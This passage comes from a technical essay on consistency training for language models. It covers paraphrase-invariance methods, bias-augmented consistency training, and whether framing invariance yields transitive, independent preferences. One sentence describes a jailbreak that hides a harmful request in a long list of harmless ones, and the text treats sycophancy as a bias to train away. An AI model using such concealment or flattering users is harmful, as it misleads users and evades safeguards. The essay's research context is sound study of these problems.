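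Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether language models give the same facts when a query is reworded. They collected 328 paraphrases of fill-in-the-blank queries about 38 relations. All the models they tested did poorly, and they proposed a training method that helped. Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, introduced swarm distillation, which takes two wordings of a question and trains the model's answer to each to match its answer to the other. The method needs no labels and treats neither wording as the original. It raised the accuracy of T0-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 9 of 11 datasets when its answers were combined across wordings.

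### Three objectives

Let $p_1, \dots, p_V$ be $V$ wordings of one question. If the correct answer $y$ is known, the simplest method is to train on all the wordings with the same label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid p_v).$$

Nothing in this loss compares one wording with another. The answers become alike only because they all approach $y$.

A second family adds a penalty for differences between the model's output distributions. Prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL), which Qiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, originally compared a clean prompt with an altered one. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis, Sadrieh adapts it to sets with no clean prompt by averaging the penalty over every pair:

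$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \binom{V}{2}^{-1} \sum_{v<w} \mathrm{JS}\!\left(\bar\pi_v \,\|\, \bar\pi_w\right).$$

Here $\bar\pi_v$ is the model's next-token distribution under wording $v$, averaged over the tokens of the correct answer, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The penalty treats the wordings symmetrically, and the label still determines which answer the model should give for all of them.

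Without labels, a method can take a vote. Let $y^*$ be the answer that the model gives to more than half of the wordings. The third objective is the first with $y^*$ in place of $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{maj}} = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid p_v).$$

An answer inferred from a majority is called a pseudo-label. If no answer has a majority, the loss is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question.

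### One training step on four wordings

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) combines majority voting with a divergence penalty. Suppose a model answers four wordings of the movie-screen question as shown below, with scores invented for illustration. Each score is the answer's average log-probability per token, and the probabilities compare only the two options.

| Wording | Score for tall person | Score for whispering couple | Probability of tall person | Model's answer |
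|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 82% | Tall person |
| 2 | −0.7 | −1.6 | 71% | Tall person |
| 3 | −1.0 | −1.2 | 55% | Tall person |
| 4 | −1.6 | −0.9 | 33% | Whispering couple |

With the settings that Hejabi and colleagues used for COPA, the training step goes like this:

1. Count the votes. Three of the four wordings favour the tall person, so this answer becomes the pseudo-label. After a 2–2 split, the method would skip the question.
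2. Train all four wordings on the pseudo-label. Measured per token, this part of the loss is the average of 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.6, or 0.95. Wording 4 contributes the most.
3. Choose a reference group. Among the wordings that voted with the majority, the pseudo-label leads by 1.5, 0.9 and 0.2. The method keeps the two with the largest leads, so wording 3 is left out even though it voted for the tall person.
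4. Pull the other wordings towards the reference group. A KL penalty compares the token distributions for wordings 3 and 4 with the average for wordings 1 and 2. Its weight grows with the gap between the two groups' mean scores for the pseudo-label, here −0.6 and −1.3. With $\sigma$ as the logistic function, the weight is $0.005 + 0.045\,\sigma(0.7/3) \approx 0.03$.
5. Bring wordings 1 and 2 closer together with a Jensen-Shannon penalty, which has a weight of 0.05.

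Training then updates the model's parameters to reduce the sum of these losses. If the answers to all four wordings had agreed by a large enough margin, there would have been no outliers to move toward the rest, and step 4 would not have applied.

Swarm distillation would have a different target. If $q_i$ is the model's current distribution under wording $i$, held fixed, and $\bar q$ is the average over all the wordings, then

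$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, \pi_v) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, \pi_v) + \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, \bar q).$$

The last term does not depend on the parameters being trained, so matching every other wording has the same effect as matching their average. In the example, the average probability given to the tall person is 60%. Swarm distillation would make the model less confident under wordings 1 and 2, while majority training would push the probability towards 100% under all four wordings.

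### Did accuracy rise with agreement?

Hejabi and colleagues measure agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a question receive the same answer. In the example above, three of the six pairs agree, so agreement is 50%. They also report F1, a correctness score that balances false positives against missed positives. The table gives averages over 11 classification datasets for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba.

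| Training | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 47.5 |
| Swarm distillation | 66.5% | 48.9 |
| Majority answers only | 78.5% | 55.9 |
| Full Flip-Flop method | 78.5% | 56.5 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the majority answers. The extra penalties added 0.6 points of F1 and did not change average agreement. Swarm distillation did not increase agreement here, although Zhou and colleagues found that it did with T0-3B, so its effect may depend on the model. The full method raised agreement by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

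The gains also extended to questions unlike those in training. When Hejabi and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on the others, agreement rose in 64 of the 80 pairings and F1 rose in 74.

The method depends on the majority answer usually being right. Before training, the majority answers had an F1 of 92.8 on COPA but only 1.2 on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Training on WiC raised agreement from 85.0% to 87.0% but lowered F1 from 11.5 to 10.0.

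Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, tried to train a model to check its answer against a paraphrase. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then answered all three wordings of each question with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama answered exactly one or two of its wordings correctly in every order, which left about 10,000 questions. The fine-tuning used an instruction to restate the question, paraphrase it, and verify that the model would choose the same option.

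To calculate his consistency score, XParaCon, Choi takes the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question. He averages this over questions and takes the negative base-2 logarithm, so a higher score means more consistency. The table shows the scores converted back to the average standard deviation, in percentage points, where lower is better.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy before → after | Spread across wordings before → after |
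|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

In four of the six rows, both measures improved. On mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, and Mistral did the reverse. Llama's large gains in consistency are hard to interpret because Choi had selected the questions on which this model was inconsistent. Almost any change to the model might have made it look more consistent on them. Choi did not use the other two models to select questions, and their improvements were smaller.

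### Comparing the training strategies

Sadrieh and Štefánik used four models to compare training methods that rely on correct labels. They trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others whose tasks did not appear in training. Besides PPCL, they tried CoIN, a contrastive method that makes the model's hidden states similar for wordings of the same question and dissimilar for different questions. The other methods used the ordinary loss and differed only in how they grouped the wordings into batches, the sets of examples used for each update.

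The main score is ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the overlap between the model's output and a reference answer. Each cell gives the average score over all wordings, then the score on the worst wording.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording per dataset | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| Many wordings, shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
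| Many wordings, one per batch | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| Many wordings, all in each batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

On three of the models, every method that used several wordings raised both the average and the worst score. On Llama3.1-8B, the average barely changed, and the worst score fell under every method except CoIN. Extra training steps explain only some of the gains. When the researchers trained the two smallest models on one wording for five times as long, the models' worst scores reached 0.354 and 0.242, well below the results with one wording per batch.

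The more elaborate objectives rarely helped enough to justify their added complexity. PPCL reduced divergence on the kinds of questions it had trained on. For Llama3.2-1B, the divergence between wordings at the start of the answer was 0.024 on new questions from the training tasks, compared with 0.109 for the model trained on a single wording. On unfamiliar tasks, however, it was 0.088, compared with 0.070 for the single-wording model. The model had learned from the penalty to treat certain wordings of certain tasks alike, and this did not carry over to other tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested one method from each family and did not tune the penalty weights for every model, so a better version might help more.

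Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend either shuffling the wordings or using only one per batch, and found that one per batch gave the most reliable gains on the worst-performing wording. They argue that putting all the wordings of a question in the same batch works less well because different wordings change the model's parameters in conflicting ways. When they computed a separate update for each wording, 57% of parameters in one Llama model and 64% in the other were raised by at least one update and lowered by another. In a thesis with much the same set-up, Sadrieh prefers random shuffling to one wording per batch, because shuffling had the highest accuracy of the batching strategies on three of the four models. The best way to arrange the wordings is unsettled, but in both works training on several wordings usually beat training on one.

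The gap between the best and worst wordings remained at 40–57% of performance in the paper. Even that gap can understate the problem, because dataset-wide scores hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model gets question A right only in wording 1 and question B right only in wording 2. Both wordings score 50%, so there is no gap, yet the model's answer to each question changes with the wording. Sadrieh estimates that, on average, 54% of the variation across wordings is of this kind. Description invariance applies to each decision, so variation within a question is the more relevant measure.

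Sadrieh reduced this variation by changing how the updates are combined. For each parameter, a method called Prompt-TIES finds which direction has the larger total update across the wordings, then averages only the updates in that direction. On the two small models, Prompt-TIES and a similar method nearly halved the variation within questions. They had no such advantage on the 8B models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters.

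More capable models still change their answers when someone searches for difficult paraphrases. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause wrong answers. They then tested OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) on paraphrases of questions it had answered correctly in their original wording. Depending on the dataset and generator, it got at least one of five paraphrases wrong for 12–26% of the questions. These rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary rewording causes errors, because the researchers rewarded the generator for finding failures. They also report that fine-tuning on the paraphrases made models more accurate on reworded questions.

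### The constant-answer problem

A model that answers "A" to every question is perfectly consistent, with zero divergence between wordings. It would even get a perfect score on Choi's measure. Choi shuffles the options but uses the same eight orders for each wording, so always choosing the first option gives the same accuracy on all three wordings.

Training with correct labels rules out giving every question the same response, because many of those responses would be wrong. PPCL relies on the same protection, which weakens as the penalty grows. On Qwen3-0.6B, Sadrieh and Štefánik found similar results for penalty weights from 0.1 to 10. At a weight of 100, the average score fell from about 0.51 to 0.35, and the score on the worst wording fell to 0.11. The gap between the best and worst wordings was also wider than at a weight of 1, so the larger penalty had not made the model steadier.

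Majority voting has a weaker safeguard against giving every question the same answer, because the pseudo-labels come from the model's own answers. If a model starts out answering "no" to almost everything, the majority answer will almost always be "no", and training will reinforce that tendency. This is probably close to what happened on WiC, where agreement was already 85% and the majority answers had an F1 near zero.

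Hejabi and colleagues therefore report F1 alongside agreement and use F1 to choose which version of the trained model to keep. This means the method needs some correct answers, even though its loss does not use them. They also examined the model's hidden states just before it answered. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, states for questions with the same correct answer moved closer together, while the groups for different answers moved slightly apart. If training had made all the states alike, the groups would have merged.

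### Questions without a correct answer

These protections all depend on knowing which answers are right, and most of the test questions have a right answer. The studies therefore show whether models can state facts or make inferences more reliably, but provide little evidence about preferences. There is no answer key for choosing between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, for example. A researcher could still measure whether a model's choices agree across wordings, but couldn't check them for accuracy. A model that always took the first option might then appear to have stable preferences, unless the researcher also varied the order of the options.

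Majority voting is also harder to justify for preferences. For factual questions, Hejabi and colleagues cite evidence that the answer a model gives most often is more likely to be correct. In the disease problem, the vote would depend on which wordings the researcher included. Suppose a model takes the certain option when the wording is about lives saved and the gamble when it is about deaths. Training on three wordings about lives saved and one about deaths would teach it to take the certain option every time. With the proportions reversed, it would learn to gamble, and with two of each, the method would skip the question. If all four wordings were about lives saved, the model would already give the same answer to each, and training on any number of such paraphrases could leave the effect of gain-loss framing in place.

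## Can a model be invariant to framing and still violate the axioms?

A model can satisfy description invariance perfectly and still violate the axioms, because invariance only requires it to give the same answer however a question is worded, while the axioms constrain the relations between its answers to different questions. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw a similar distinction for consistency training in general, arguing that developers should train language models on the relations between answers, not only on one answer at a time.

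The simplest relation is an invariance,

$$f(g(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer to the prompt $x$, and $g$ changes the prompt in a way that should not matter, such as adding a user's opinion. Other relations connect the answers to different questions. In one of the paper's examples, a model that learns "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan" should then reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Pres and colleagues treat this as an equivariance, $f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$, where changing the question by $g$ should change the answer by a matching $g'$.

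Both kinds of relation fit a single score for $n$ prompts and their answers:

$$\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n}) = \mathbb{1}\left[R(x_{1:n}) \rightarrow S(y_{1:n})\right] - 1.$$

$R$ is the relation between prompts that belong together, and $S$ is the relation their answers should have. The score is $-1$ if $R$ holds for the prompts but $S$ does not hold for their answers, and 0 otherwise. For sycophancy, $R$ holds when two prompts ask the same thing but reveal different user preferences, and $S$ holds when the two answers mean the same.

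None of the paper's eight case studies concerns choices between lotteries, but transitivity and independence can also be expressed with the score. For transitivity, $R$ would pick out three prompts that offer A or B, B or C, and C or A, and $S$ would hold unless the answers form a cycle. The score must consider all three answers together because any two answers from a cycle also occur in some transitive ranking. If a score that compared only pairs of answers penalised the cycle, it would also penalise transitive models.

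Independence relates the answers to only two prompts. One offers $q$ or $r$, and the other offers the same lotteries with $s$ mixed into both. This is an equivariance, since mixing $s$ into the options should mix $s$ into the chosen one. If the model answers "option 1" or "option 2" and the numbering stays the same, independence takes the form $f(g(x)) = f(x)$. A developer could therefore train for independence with the BCT loss unchanged, but the paired prompts would have to describe different decisions.

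With the pairs that researchers have actually used, the main objectives penalise the following.

| Objective | Invariance | Completeness | Transitivity | Continuity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT and on-policy training | Yes, for the trained cues | No | No | No | No |
| ACT, AttCT and MLPCT | Indirectly, through internal values | No | No | No | No |
| RMCT | Yes, for the rate of the suggested answer | No | No | No | No |
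| Majority vote or divergence penalty | Yes, for the trained wordings | No | No | No | No |
| Correct labels on every wording | Yes, for the trained wordings | Only through the labels | Only through the labels | Only through the labels | Only through the labels |
| Preference fine-tuning with a reward model | No | Built in for responses | Built in for responses | No | No |

Labels could penalise any violation of the axioms if they marked choices between lotteries by expected utility, but the labels in the paraphrase studies answer questions of fact or inference. Preference fine-tuning trains a model on judgements about which of two responses is better. The usual version first fits a reward model, which gives every response a score, and a ranking by score cannot contain a cycle. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) argues that this makes the method ill-suited to learning from intransitive judgements.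 But the scores rank responses to a prompt, not the lotteries that the prompt describes, so a model trained this way could still choose lottery A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate prompts.

Completeness and continuity matter less here. If a model responds to both the clean and wrapped prompts that it can't rank two options, it violates completeness, but BCT doesn't penalize it. Continuity is almost impossible to test, because a model that refuses a one-in-a-million risk of death might accept one in a billion. The rest of the argument therefore concerns transitivity and independence.

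### The optimum of the BCT loss

Let $c$ be a clean prompt, $w$ its wrapped version, $\pi_0$ the model before training and $\pi_\theta$ the model during training. Chua and colleagues sampled the target responses at temperature 1, the setting at which responses appear as often as the model's own probabilities imply. Averaged over such samples, the BCT loss splits into two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
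\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid c)}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid w)\right]
&= -\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid c) \log \pi_0(y \mid c) + \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid c) \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid c)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid w)} \\
&= H\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid c)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid c) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid w)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied the original clean responses are, and training cannot change it. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when

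$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid w) = \pi_0(\cdot \mid c).$$

Suppose the original model picks A over B 70% of the time on the clean prompt and 40% of the time on the wrapped one. The loss starts at 0.79, falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the wrapped rate reaches 70%, and rises to 0.76 if the rate goes up to 90%. BCT reproduces how often the model makes each choice, including how often it contradicts itself.

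If the original model usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A on clean prompts, the BCT loss is lowest when the trained model has the same cycle on wrapped prompts. The same is true of violations of independence. If the original model's choices are coherent on clean prompts but a user's remarks make them incoherent, training restores their coherence.

This result assumes that the model has enough capacity to match all the target distributions at once and that the training data represent those distributions well. With one saved response per prompt and many passes over the data, a large model could memorise the samples, which would turn a 70% preference into a fixed answer. Irpan and colleagues make only one pass, which reduces this risk.

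The model's responses to clean prompts must also stay the same. The BCT loss covers only wrapped prompts, so it doesn't prevent them from drifting. Drift could remove a cycle or create one, and the loss doesn't push the model toward either outcome.

Finally, the derivation assumes that researchers keep every response they sample. If they keep only some, as Irpan and colleagues did for jailbreaks, the model learns the distribution of the kept responses. A filter could also remove cycles, but it would have to compare responses to different questions, because choosing C over A is fine on its own.

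Most of the other methods have the same kind of optimum. The reverse KL divergence in on-policy training, the reward in RMCT and the penalties for disagreement between paraphrases all provide no further training signal once the answers match, whatever those answers are. ACT constrains the model less, because a model can match the activations on the shared suffix and still use the cue's tokens when it writes a response. Its loss has no term for the axioms either.

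### An invariant model with circular preferences

Imagine a model that buys cloud storage for a company. It prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A. It makes the same choices whether the offers come as a table or a paragraph, and regardless of what the user says about them. Its choices depend only on which suppliers are on offer, so it satisfies description invariance. If it always chooses this way, its BCT loss on these choices is zero.

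If the company starts with supplier A and a broker charges $5 per switch, the model will pay to switch to C, then to B, then back to A. Each cycle costs the company $15 and leaves it with the supplier it started with.

The company loses money even if the model sometimes declines an offer. If the model accepts each offer only 70% of the time, the broker needs about 4.3 offers per cycle on average instead of three, but still collects $15. A model that remembered having just left supplier A might refuse to pay to return, which would avoid the loss without making its preferences transitive. Description invariance would not prevent the loss, because the model would accept the same trades however the broker described them.

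Preferences like these need not be arbitrary. The regret theories of Bell and of Loomes and Sugden, which Tversky and Kahneman cite in their 1986 paper, allow them while keeping invariance.

### An invariant model with the Allais pattern

An agent showing the Allais pattern prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefers a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. A model could produce this pattern by multiplying each prize by a weight that depends on its probability. The weights below are invented, but they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, as in Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory.

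| Option | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $30 for certain | 1.00 | 30.0 |
| 80% chance of $45 | 0.60 | 27.0 |
| 25% chance of $30 | 0.29 | 8.7 |
| 20% chance of $45 | 0.26 | 11.7 |

The model takes the option with the higher score, so it shows the Allais pattern. Each score depends only on the prize and its probability, so the model's choices are the same in every wording. They violate only the independence axiom. They are still complete and transitive, because any two scores can be compared and scores cannot form a cycle.

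The model needs a more careful rule for lotteries with several prizes. If it weighted the probability of each prize separately, a 6% chance and a 1% chance of the same $45 could score more than a single 7% chance, and its choice would depend on how the prizes were listed. An agent that followed a theory that drops only cancellation, such as Machina's or Quiggin's, would be invariant to framing with any number of prizes and still violate the cancellation axiom.

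This model can also lose money for certain. Suppose it holds a ticket with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where it would receive $30. Before the game starts, a trader offers to change the prize to an 80% chance of $45, for a fee of 10 cents. The model treats the two-stage game as equivalent to its one-stage version, so it compares a 25% chance of $30 with a 20% chance of $45 and accepts. If it reaches the second stage, it prefers a sure $30 to its 80% chance of $45, so it pays another 10 cents to change back.

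The model always ends up with what the original ticket would have paid, minus a 10-cent fee and, a quarter of the time, another 10 cents.

Most of Tversky and Kahneman's students would probably have refused the first trade, because they chose as if they had already reached the second stage. Their framing error would have protected them. Training a model to treat the two versions alike, without changing its preference for certainty, would remove that protection. Better invariance can therefore make an agent easier to exploit if its other inconsistencies remain.

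### A model that is coherent only within each frame

The converse fails as well, since a model can satisfy all four axioms in every frame and still be open to exploitation. Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper describes a suitable pair of problems. They asked 126 people to imagine being $300 richer and to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing, and 72% chose the sure gain. They asked 128 others to imagine being $500 richer and to choose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing, and 64% chose the gamble. The final amounts are the same in both problems, either $400 for certain or an even chance of $300 or $500.

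A model could reproduce both majority choices by using the square root of the gain as its utility in the first frame and minus the square root of the loss in the second.

| Frame | Utility of the certain option | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains, starting from $300 | 10.0 | 7.1 | Certain option |
| Losses, starting from $500 | −10.0 | −7.1 | Gamble |

The model maximises expected utility in each frame, so a test of the axioms that kept to one frame would find nothing wrong.

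A trader who controls the descriptions can exploit the difference between frames. Suppose the model holds the gamble, and the trader describes the options as gains and offers the certain $400 in exchange for the gamble and a $10 fee. The model would pay up to $50 for this exchange, so it accepts. The trader then describes the same options as losses and offers to reverse the exchange for another $10. The model would pay up to $25 for that, so it accepts again. It now holds the original gamble and is $20 poorer, and the trader can repeat the offers with new descriptions.

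*Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) describes a similar result from a casino experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic, which used real money. Participants both chose between bets and set prices for them. Of those who chose the likelier bet over the long shot, 81% put a higher price on the long shot. Some participants kept paying the experimenters to switch between the bets without playing them. This reversal violated procedure invariance rather than description invariance.

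BCT would remove the money pump in the $400 example, whichever description was used as the clean prompt. If it were the gain description, the trained model would prefer the certain option under both descriptions and refuse to buy back the gamble. If it were the loss description, the model would refuse the first exchange.

### When invariance removes a cycle, and when it adds one

Suppose the storage model receives the same facts about three suppliers in three layouts, one starting with price, one with speed and one with customer support, and it gives too much weight to whatever comes first.

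| Layout | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price first | A | B | C |
| Speed first | B | C | A |
| Support first | C | A | B |

Each layout produces a transitive ranking. But if someone asks about A and B with price first, B and C with speed first, and C and A with support first, the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. BCT can remove this cycle by using the price-first layout as the clean prompt. The model then learns to rank A above B and B above C in all three layouts, so it picks A over C.

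Majority voting would have the opposite effect. The model's preferences are coherent within each layout, but A beats B in the price and support layouts, B beats C in the price and speed layouts, and C beats A in the speed and support layouts, so the majority answers form the cycle. Training the model on these answers, as in the Flip-Flop method, would make it perfectly invariant and give it circular preferences in all three layouts. Training each choice towards its average rate, as RMCT can do without a clean prompt, would leave every choice at two to one in favour of the cycle, so the model would also become incoherent in every layout.

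This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with layouts in place of voters. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose that cycles in real models' choices arise from a mixture of transitive orderings. But they find cycles even when the wording is fixed, and training towards one frame would not be enough to remove those.

Cycles can also arise without any change in framing, when each comparison uses a different criterion. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) constructs cyclic training data from responses with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. It takes three responses to the same prompt and compares each pair on a different quality, so that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. These results don't conflict, because each concerns a different quality. The supplier cycle is an error only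 because the layouts contain the same facts and the company wants an overall judgement.

### Combining separate decisions

Invariance can also help when an agent faces two decisions at once, as in Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles. A standard description of that problem would list all four combinations of choices, assuming that the gambles are independent.

| Choice between gains | Choice between losses | Combined result | Average |
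|---|---|---|---|
| Sure $240 | Sure loss of $750 | Certain loss of $510 | −$510 |
| Sure $240 | 75% chance of losing $1,000 | 25% chance of +$240, 75% chance of −$760 | −$510 |
| 25% chance of $1,000 | Sure loss of $750 | 25% chance of +$250, 75% chance of −$750 | −$500 |
| 25% chance of $1,000 | 75% chance of losing $1,000 | 6.25% chance of +$1,000, 37.5% chance of $0, 56.25% chance of −$1,000 | −$500 |

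Most people chose the second combination when the decisions appeared separately, and only 3% chose the third, which is better in every respect. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar pattern when a different group answered a modified version with real payoffs.

Invariance between the two formats would prevent this mistake if the training targets came from the combined format and the model recognised the better option there. If the targets came from the separate format, training would teach the model to pick the worse combination even from a list that made the comparison obvious. BCT's loss would be equally low in both cases, because it depends only on whether the responses match.

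This kind of invariance also requires more than rewording one question. The right choice between gains can depend on the choice between losses, so the model has to consider both. If the decisions are in separate conversations, rewording one will not reveal the combination. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people make many real decisions one at a time and would often reverse them if they combined the options.

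### From invariance to independence

The same paper's two-stage game shows how invariance can contribute to independence. For any lotteries $q$, $r$ and $s$ and any probability $p$, we consider three choices.

1. Choose between $q$ and $r$.
2. Choose between $q$ and $r$ in advance, for a second stage that occurs with probability $p$. If it doesn't occur, the result is $s$ either way.
3. Choose between the mixtures $(q, p;\, s, 1-p)$ and $(r, p;\, s, 1-p)$.

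An agent that ignores the first stage, because it is the same for both options, will choose the same way in 1 and 2. Choices 2 and 3 offer the same probabilities of the same results, so an invariant agent will choose the same way in both. An agent that ignores the first stage and is also invariant must therefore choose the same way in 1 and 3, which is what independence requires.

For the $30 and $45 gambles, with $p = 0.25$ and $s$ equal to nothing, 78% of students preferred the $30 in choice 1, 74% in choice 2 and 42% in choice 3, so most of the inconsistency appeared between choices 2 and 3. A question about an epidemic gave a similar result. Tversky and Kahneman told respondents that there was a 10% probability that a particular virus carried the disease, and that lives were at risk only if it did. Respondents chose as if the virus were certainly involved, but chose differently when they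 saw the overall probabilities.

If a model behaved like these students, a developer could move it towards independence by using its answers to the two-stage version as targets for the one-stage version. The 42% would rise towards 74%, close to the 78% for the sure $30. Using the one-stage answers as targets instead would lower the 74% towards 42% and leave the Allais pattern intact. The trader could then exploit the model by charging for swaps before and after the first stage.

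This argument relies on the cancellation principle as well as invariance. Cancellation here means ignoring the first stage, and it already contains most of the content of independence. Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper reports that people follow cancellation when the wording makes the shared result obvious and often violate it otherwise. Leonard Savage and Howard Raiffa had earlier reworded Allais's problems to make the principle more compelling. If a model did not ignore the first stage even in the two-stage wording, making its other answers match the ones it gives there would not bring it closer to satisfying independence.

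### Whether current training pairs include these changes

Chua and colleagues trained on one type of cue, a user's suggested answer, which they negated in some prompts and inserted at different points. Their tests covered eight other biases, including incorrect examples, a flawed argument and an irrelevant fact. One test involves bets, and checks whether examples that judge past bets by their results lead the model away from judging a new bet by its expected value. This test has a correct answer, so it measures whether the model can apply a rule rather than which bet it prefers.

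Irpan and colleagues used similar suggestions to train against sycophancy. Some of their jailbreaks hid a harmful request in a long list of harmless ones, but the model did not have to combine its decisions about them. The paraphrase studies reworded individual questions that tested factual knowledge, inference and similar skills. None of these training sets was designed to include gambles split into stages, pairs of decisions merged into one, or gains restated as losses.

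Experiments would be needed to show whether the existing pairs teach these changes indirectly, but one of Chua and colleagues' results gives some reason for doubt. When two responses swapped places, the model changed its judgement of them 51% of the time before training, 49% after BCT and 48% after the control training. They suggest that BCT did not help because the prompt contained no biasing text to ignore. Restating a gain as a loss does not add such text either.

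Developers could generate the missing pairs fairly easily. A short program can split a 25% chance into two stages or list the combined results of two gambles. Pres and colleagues propose using language models to write related prompts and judge whether the answers are consistent, which would extend the approach to decisions described in ordinary prose. The developer would still have to decide which version's answer to use as the training target.

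Penalizing incoherence directly would create a problem similar to the constant-answer problem, because an agent that values every lottery equally is invariant and satisfies all four axioms. A model that ranked suppliers alphabetically would also have transitive preferences, but its ranking would not help the company choose a good supplier. To avoid such solutions, Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency scores with ordinary training or limiting how far the model can change.

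### What a framing effect implies about consistency

Gold and List give a condition for when an agent is open to framing effects. In their theory, a person considers a series of statements one by one before deciding whether one option is better than another. She starts with a disposition to accept or not accept each statement on its own. If the statements she has already accepted imply an answer to the next, she adopts that answer, even against her initial disposition. Otherwise, she follows the disposition.

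In the disease problem, a person might be disposed to accept both that it is not worth risking saving nobody when another programme saves some people for certain, and that it is unacceptable to consign some people to certain death when another programme might prevent every death. She knows the facts about the two programmes. When they are described in terms of lives saved, she thinks of the first principle and chooses the certain option. When they are described in terms of deaths, she thinks of the second and chooses the gamble.

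She can hold both principles without noticing a conflict because neither is the negation of the other. Gold and List call her dispositions implicitly inconsistent, meaning that one consistent set of statements she accepts implies an answer and another implies its negation. They show that the order in which she considers the statements can change her decision if and only if her dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about it. This inconsistency is the logical condition for a framing effect. The empirical condition is that two presentations of the problem actually lead her to consider the statements in orders that produce different decisions.

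A framing effect therefore implies an inconsistency, but a person can be inconsistent without showing a framing effect. If she held both principles but always thought of the first one, she would choose the certain option under every description. Gold and List say that more research is needed on when different presentations will produce different orders.

If this theory applied to language models, consistency training could either remove one of the conflicting principles or just stop the trained descriptions from triggering it. The training loss would be the same in both cases, but in the second case a new description could still reverse the choice. Gold and List wrote about people, so this is an extrapolation, but it gives a reason to test a trained model on kinds of reframing that it has not seen.

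Their condition concerns logical consistency, which is not the same as satisfying the axioms. Suppose an agent accepts that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. If it also accepts that "better than" is transitive, its dispositions are implicitly inconsistent. It would conclude that A is better than C if it started from the first two comparisons and transitivity, but the opposite if it started from the third, so its answer could depend on the order of the questions. If it does not accept transitivity, the three comparisons do not contradict each other and reordering them will not change its choices, so it can be immune to this kind of framing and still pay the broker $15 per cycle.

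## Which prompt features are irrelevant, and do trained models learn the difference?

An invariance objective compares prompts that somebody has already judged to pose the same problem. Pres and colleagues' scoring rule represents this judgement as a relation $R$ between prompts. BCT also depends on such a judgement, because whoever pairs a clean prompt with a wrapped one assumes that the added text doesn't change the right answer. If that assumption is false, training still reduces the loss, but the model learns to ignore something it should have used.

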